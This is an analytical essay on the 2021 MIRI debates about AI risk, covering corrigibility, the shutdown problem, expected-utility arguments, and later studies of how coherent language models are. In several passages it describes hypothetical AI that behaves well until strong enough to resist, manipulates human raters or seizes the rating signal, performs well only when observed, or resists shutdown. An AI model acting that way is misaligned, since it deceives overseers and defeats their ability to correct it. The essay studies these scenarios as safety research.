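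Shah doubted even that. On November 13 he said he was relatively optimistic because he didn't believe that an AGI must be so coherent that corrigibility can't work. Later theory gives him some support. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 paper's criteria across a broad class of decision problems, which fits MIRI's experience. But it also proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements. A strict ranking breaks the continuity axiom, because no improvement in the task can make up for even a tiny added risk to safety. Continuity is the axiom for which Bales found no money pump, so the threat of exploitation gives an AI no clear reason to abandon the ranking.

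*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown without trying to prevent or cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, since we might want it to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. These proposals weaken the claim that corrigibility and effective planning can't go together. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about training, and the proposals don't show whether ordinary training would produce both.

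### How confident to be

Shah agreed with most of Yudkowsky's individual points. He accepted that anyone who wanted to guarantee safety would have to solve these problems, but not that leaving them unsolved meant near-certain death. He offered an uncharitable diagnosis, which he said he did not believe, of a "Murphy bias", the assumption that the worst will happen unless someone has an ironclad argument for safety. When he tried to construct a comparably strong argument for doom, he kept finding replies. For example, he answered the point that human values are complicated by saying that a superintelligence will know what they are. He also replied that training on safe tasks may turn out well, even though it relies on luck.

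Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to rockets. A new rocket tends to explode even after careful work, because the strains and temperatures inside it are large compared with what the materials can bear. Engineers who misjudge a rocket don't usually discover that the steel was stronger than they thought. He also cited experiments in which people's expected case for a project is indistinguishable from their best case, and the actual outcome is worse than their worst case. He concluded that forecasters should be pessimistic enough that outcomes are better than they expect as often as they are worse. People in most fields learn this from early failures, but he expected that in AI the failure would kill everyone before the optimists could learn from it.

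Soares suggested an optimist might respond that many things work out easily, and that we notice them less because people solve them and move on. The rocket comparison is a good reason to distrust a first design, but it justifies near-certainty only if we already know that alignment resembles rocketry.

Shah proposed a bet that alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they tried ideas and watched them fail. Yudkowsky replied that the failure he had in mind kills everyone, and that he was describing attitudes he could already see. Shah withdrew the offer because nobody can collect on a bet about extinction. They could perhaps have bet on smaller failures instead. Yudkowsky said a little later that early failures do teach people something, as when the Dartmouth project of the 1950s failed to produce strong AI in a summer and its researchers learned that the problem was harder than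 they had hoped.

Shah suspected that the real disagreement was about the phrase "first try". He accepted that the first failure with a superintelligence nobody can control would be fatal. He mostly rejected the idea that we can learn almost nothing about that moment from work on weaker systems. He saw three arguments for it: weaker systems may lack some core of general intelligence, they may behave well only until they are strong enough to rebel, or progress may be too fast for anyone to study the last safe ones. Yudkowsky's position turned out to be less extreme. He said researchers learned from the Dartmouth failure that AI was hard, but they didn't learn how to build AGI in 1957.

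They returned to bias in March 2022, in the public question session *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). A commenter argued that people who imagine a solution piece by piece overlook conflicts between the pieces, and so become too optimistic. For example, if we treat "even" and "odd" as independent, we conclude that a quarter of all numbers are both. Shah replied that the same error can also make people too pessimistic. If we treat "even" and "divisible by four" as independent, we conclude that one number in eight is both, when the correct figure is one in four.

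His real example was OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota. People had thought it would need separate solutions for long-term planning, teamwork and much else, but a standard learning algorithm with a few adjustments was enough. This shows that a long list of requirements doesn't always make success unlikely, and that we can't assume the direction of the bias. It doesn't show that alignment will be easy, because the surprise was about how easily AI becomes capable.

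### The charge of circularity

Much of the November 13 conversation concerned whether a future GPT-5 could predict scientific writing without reasoning toward goals. Afterward Shah wrote that he kept asking why an AI would have a misaligned goal and kept hearing that a capable AI *with* a misaligned goal would kill the people in its way. As an answer to his question, this was circular. He could supply four arguments himself, without endorsing them:

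1. Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned.
2. The feedback people give is unlikely to express the right goal, and even small errors are fatal.
3. Many misaligned goals fit good feedback, because an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to stop.
4. The one known example of strategically aware intelligence, humanity, is misaligned with the process that created it.

He asked whether these were Yudkowsky's reasons or whether he was missing something deeper.

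The charge exactly fits the Goomba comparison, which starts from a goal that humans obstruct, but it is less fair to the dialogue as a whole. Soares had explained why training might strengthen competence more than values, and Yudkowsky had mentioned on the first day that natural selection did not give humans a desire for reproductive success itself. But neither had offered these points as the answer to Shah's question. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was unhappy to let the series end with the question unanswered, and he added two replies.

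One reason is that training an AI on a precise score gives it aims that happen to agree with the score in the training environment, at its current level of ability, rather than the aim of getting a high score. When the AI becomes powerful enough to act in very different circumstances, it can still plan well, but its aims no longer agree with the score. Similarly, natural selection favored those of our ancestors who passed on their genes, but their descendants built Moon rockets without caring much whether that helped spread their genes.

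In his other reply, Yudkowsky grants that training might work perfectly. But people can show an AI only their ratings of what is good, and those ratings contain systematic errors. For example, people treat losses differently from equal gains. An AI that correctly learned what produces high ratings would learn these errors too, and would find that it could get higher ratings by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the rating signal. More experiments wouldn't correct it, because it would already be right about the ratings. Yudkowsky said he had proposed in about 2001 that an AI should learn people's true values from flawed evidence, but had never found a reliable way to do it.

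These replies answer the charge of circularity, because neither assumes a misaligned goal. Together they cover both the case where training misses its target and the case where it hits it. They mostly develop arguments Shah had already listed, from human evolution and from faulty feedback, so he learned more about which reasons Yudkowsky relied on than about new ones.

The two replies don't justify Yudkowsky's confidence. Evolution is a single case, and it worked on creatures with no concept of genetic fitness. Shah had pointed out on November 13 that an AGI would already understand human concepts from its training data, so training might only have to connect its motivation to the right ones. The reply about ratings depends on the AI pushing the rating as high as it can in every situation, including by force. An AI that pursued good ratings less relentlessly might inherit its raters' errors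 without doing anything catastrophic, and Shah doubted that an AGI had to be so relentless. The AI could also learn roughly what the raters meant, a case that falls between the two replies. Yudkowsky knew of no reliable way to bring that about, which is a good reason for alarm but doesn't show that the outcome is improbable.

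## Theory against evidence in Shah's newsletter, and what later systems show

Shah was wary of confident arguments for catastrophe well before the 2021 dialogue. In issue 80 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, from 2020, he summarized AI Impacts' interviews with four researchers who expected people to solve AI safety "by default". The four included Shah himself and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later took part in the MIRI conversations.

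### Strong arguments and plausible ones

Christiano began by observing that people will try to build AI that does what they want. He then considered two arguments for doom. The first is that an AI that wanted to kill people would behave well until it could succeed, so nobody could tell it apart from a harmless one. The second is that nobody has a precise concept of doing the right thing, so developers can't select systems for it. He thought both arguments could fail because the problem might never arise, a little effort might fix it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. He estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%.

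Shah commented that MIRI considers its arguments very strong, while Christiano finds them plausible but doesn't treat them as extremely strong evidence. This extra uncertainty made Christiano much more optimistic, and Shah mostly agreed with him. Small differences in confidence compound across the steps of an argument. Someone who is 97% sure of each step in a four-step argument should be about 89% sure of the conclusion, while someone who is 70% sure of each step should be about 24% sure.

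In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists, who give priority to the far future, did nothing more about it. The estimate excludes other dangers from AI, and he gave it before adjusting for other researchers' views. It also depends on gradual progress. If AI improved in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he said he was very confused about what that world would look like.

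He gave another figure in December 2021, in issue 170 of the *Alignment Newsletter*. Joe Carlsmith had split the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims and multiplied their probabilities to get 5% by 2070. Shah used his own probabilities and got 3%, which he then raised to about 4%. He called these differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Soares objected that splitting an argument into many claims tends to make the final probability too low. Both of Shah's figures predate ChatGPT and reflect his views at the time.

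Most of Shah's optimism in 2019 came from two general beliefs, that the arguments for AI risk were not watertight and that AI researchers would see warning signs and not ignore them. He thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly do so by deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a less harmful deception first. He pointed out that much research on fairness followed once someone noticed AI systems were unfair. A less hopeful commenter described a culture in machine learning of trying random fixes until something appears to work.

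Shah later summarized a stronger objection, from a debate about how suddenly AI will improve. A misaligned AI that could hide only 95% of its deceptions would not attempt any until it could hide them all. He said he believed this and the other ideas in that debate at least to some degree. To the extent that it is true, people can't count on deception to give an early warning. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 shows that at least some dangerous behavior becomes visible before it is fatal. But Shah also predicted that researchers would fix the underlying cause, and a visible incident doesn't show that they will.

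In the same interview, he doubted that every sufficiently powerful AI would look like an expected utility maximizer. By that he meant a system that divides neatly into a goal and a model of the world, so that the same intelligence could serve any goal. His 2018 post used the term more broadly, so that everything looks like an expected utility maximizer. He thought systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like a grab bag of heuristics that tend to earn reward, and he expected the heuristics to become more general without ever separating into a goal and a world model.

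### The published verdict

Shah published his account of the September debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky in January 2022, in issue 171 of the *Alignment Newsletter*. He expressed "violent agreement" that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is a major danger, and that people will build systems capable of it. He gave three reasons for being more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

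One was that some methods postpone the danger without removing it. If an AI only states plans and people carry them out, a lethal plan has to be complicated enough to fool the people following it. Such methods might work until an AI is capable of a pivotal act. He also thought an AI's reasoning might serve a good enough goal without much work on alignment, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects. He called the first two possibilities "non-trivially probable". Anyone who accepts even that modest claim has to reject the view that doom is nearly certain.

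The emails in the log that Shah and Yudkowsky published show that the dialogue barely changed this verdict. Shah's draft of November 6 contains the same opinion in almost the same words, with "narrow AI" where the published version has "non-scary AI". He did change his description of Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky's "main argument" became his argument "in this dialogue". The draft also said that Yudkowsky thought it plausible but unlikely that a limited AI could do better alignment research than humans. Yudkowsky answered that it was not plausible at all, because asking for a safely weak system to do world-saving work is like asking for "nonwet water". In the published version, Yudkowsky's view is that an AI that helps enough to make a difference is almost certainly dangerous already.

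Shah wished the debate had spent more time on that claim. He expected shallow heuristics to deepen gradually until they amounted to consequentialist planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, researchers will have a long series of intermediate systems to study and use, and what they learn from one should mostly apply to the next.

### Ngo's request for predictions

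Ngo wanted to know what evidence supported Yudkowsky's use of expected utility theory, and in their second published conversation they argued about whether the theory had ever made a successful prediction. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo program as evidence, since creatures that evolution had shaped to survive on the savannah went to the Moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know.

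Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions sound like common sense. People want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which correctly predicts that people enjoy sex but which people give no credit for this because they already knew it. He added that we had only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and both had already happened.

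In a later written exchange, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was treating probability theory as the same kind of theory as Newtonian gravity. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict that Neptune existed, but Yudkowsky saw probability theory as a tool for reasoning, which nobody tests that way. He thought the right question was how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was precise enough to predict anything, and gave George Soros's theory of reflexivity as an example of a concept that isn't.

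One commenter tried to meet Ngo's request with an example from bacteria. Many bacteria can turn substance A into substance B and B back into A. If the round trip uses up energy, running both reactions would be a money pump, so a bacterium should suppress one of them. More generally, it should be possible to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Where this fails, the commenter expected that the cell was getting some benefit biologists had missed. Another commenter worried that this excuse could protect the theory from any result. The first replied that if biologists investigated an exception and found no hidden benefit, that would count heavily against the theory.

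This is a real prediction, but it concerns organisms that natural selection has already made efficient. Yudkowsky is right that no experiment could refute the theorem itself. But his claim that training will produce AI systems close to the theorem's ideal agent is a forecast, and Ngo had good reason to ask how accurate such forecasts had been.

Yudkowsky had described one failure himself, earlier the same day. In the 2000s he had argued that AI could advance very quickly by improving itself. AI then did advance quickly, but for the duller reason that people used far more computing power. He called his old argument a correct one about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that it had relied on an unstated and false premise, that nothing else would happen first to make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed. His argument about consequentialism needs a similar premise, which the theorem doesn't supply.

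He did make one prediction about AI, which is that a large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problems will tend to value some outcomes more than others and judge some futures more likely than others. By default, it will roughly multiply value by likelihood to decide how to divide limited resources among competing plans. Ngo pointed out that nobody could check this yet, though researchers have since tested part of it.

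### Mechanisms and selection

On November 13, Shah suggested that his disagreement with Yudkowsky might also come from different views on whether arguments about a system's internal mechanisms deserve more trust than arguments about what training selects for. If developers reward replies that people rate highly, the argument from selection is that they will get a system that writes highly rated replies. An argument from mechanisms is about what has to happen inside the system for it to succeed.

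Yudkowsky argued from the mechanisms that a capability requires. In his view, a network that can predict text about multiplication must contain something that multiplies, so a future GPT-5 that could predict what scientists will write about new problems must contain something that does science. It would have to form hypotheses, notice where they fail and adjust them, which humans do by pursuing goals. He compared optimists to alchemists who hope for a metal that shines like gold, is as hard as steel and heals itself like flesh. They can keep this hope only as long as they know nothing about the structures that produce these properties.

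Shah was willing to assume that a powerful AI would reason backward from a target. But human scientists pursue predictions as a step toward something else, and most wouldn't want to take over the world to do the best possible science. So he still wanted to know what the AI's final goal would be. Yudkowsky described one possibility, in which training produces a small mind with 66 separate drives that together result in good predictions. As the system grew, these drives could merge into a single utility function, and the best way to satisfy it might be to transform the universe. From then on, the system would predict well only while it expected someone to check.

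In this story, as in Grace's argument, pressure toward coherence acts on drives that already exist. The story offers a possible mechanism in answer to Shah's question, but no reason to think it is the most likely one.

Shah conceded that arguments about mechanisms would be stronger if we had perfect knowledge, but he was asking about the arguments people actually have. Selection arguments have a serious weakness, since a system whose goal is to give good replies gets the same ratings as one that gives them only when observed. We could tell them apart only by knowing the mechanism. But people can also be wrong about mechanisms, and Yudkowsky's reasoning about GPT-5 led to a forecast that we can now compare with events.

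### The GPT-5 forecast

Yudkowsky doubted that a text-trained system would ever learn the deep patterns behind science. He saw mammals' spatial reasoning, early humans' handaxes and children's play with Lego as steps toward understanding causes and engineering, whereas human writing contains only the results. He thought gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments, would need a similar series of steps, and he didn't see one in text. He said a network the size of a galaxy "might find something". He expected that a descendant of MuZero that kept learning throughout its existence would end the world while text-only GPT-5s were still bad at designing nanotechnology.

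He had been cautious before about what scaling would achieve. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, he called it some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had more or less predicted it, but he was not convinced that a version with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many, would match human performance.

Shah thought training on text and human judgments would eventually reach the deep patterns, and would have been very surprised if it took anything like a galaxy. If the simplest method failed, he expected an alternative to work, such as imitating a human who reasons well, still using only text. He also expected researchers to find ways for networks to spend more computation on harder problems. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that the text-only method was unlikely to be competitive.

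By 2026, models that began as text predictors were contributing to original research. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped mathematicians find the initial proofs of three theorems in a single paper. The mathematicians wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves, sometimes starting from the AI's versions. Shah was right on the broad point that a path from text to original research existed. Both men underestimated how competitive that path would be, since the leading systems descend from language models, not game players like MuZero.

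The test is imperfect because developers no longer train models the way the two men discussed. Yudkowsky's forecast was about a plain stack of transformer layers, the standard design for language models, trained on human text and then on human ratings. He said even small changes to the architecture might cancel the bet, whatever people called the result. Today's models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a hard problem can get more computation than a single pass through the network allows. Developers also train them on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the answer, and let them run code. This gives them some of the practical experience Yudkowsky thought text lacked, so it is unclear whether text and human ratings alone would have been enough.

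This outcome is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's arguments about mechanisms less, because he didn't foresee a path that developers soon found. It is a weaker reason to worry less about danger, because he had said that if a modified GPT-5 did learn the more powerful kind of work, it would go wrong in the same ways as the descendant of MuZero.

### Measuring whether models are coherent

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs to 23 models and asked each which outcome it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results.

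They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

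As models grew, the fit improved and the models became more decisive. Circular preferences, like those of the pizza agent, became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are circular.

Shah's 2018 construction shows that a utility function over universe-histories can fit any behavior. It doesn't account for this result, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance, and a model could easily have failed the test. The result therefore supports the first part of Yudkowsky's prediction, that capable networks value some outcomes more than others in a consistent way.

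The evidence for completeness is weaker. The researchers treat decisiveness as a proxy for it, but a model that must answer A or B can't indicate that it is unable to rank them. Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would look like an ordinary preference in this test. The test also relies mainly on models' stated preferences. As with Shah's twitching robot, knowledge need not lead to action, and a language model could rank 500 outcomes without trying to bring any of them about. The researchers say only that such utilities could lead to goal-directed behavior.

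*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures coherence through mistakes. It tests an idea that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. The paper divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has no bias and a variance of 9. Both models have a total error of 9, but only the first makes the same mistake every time. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

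The distinction matters for safety because a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal makes errors of bias, while errors of variance are more like industrial accidents. In a synthetic environment, the researchers found that variance came to dominate as models grew larger. One would expect the opposite if greater capability mainly made a system better at pursuing a mistaken goal.

But variance can make up a larger share of a model's error without the model becoming less reliable. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 while variance stays at 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, yet error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. The percentage rises only because the model makes fewer mistakes of the dangerous kind. The measure also depends on what counts as the right answer. If that is whatever the developers rewarded, a model that reliably did it would have little error of either kind, even if they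 had rewarded the wrong thing.

The two papers can both be right, because a model could have a clear ranking of outcomes on average and still fail unpredictably on a particular task. Mazeika and colleagues combine repeated answers and treat inconsistency as noise around a stable average, while *The Hot Mess of AI* counts that inconsistency as part of the result.
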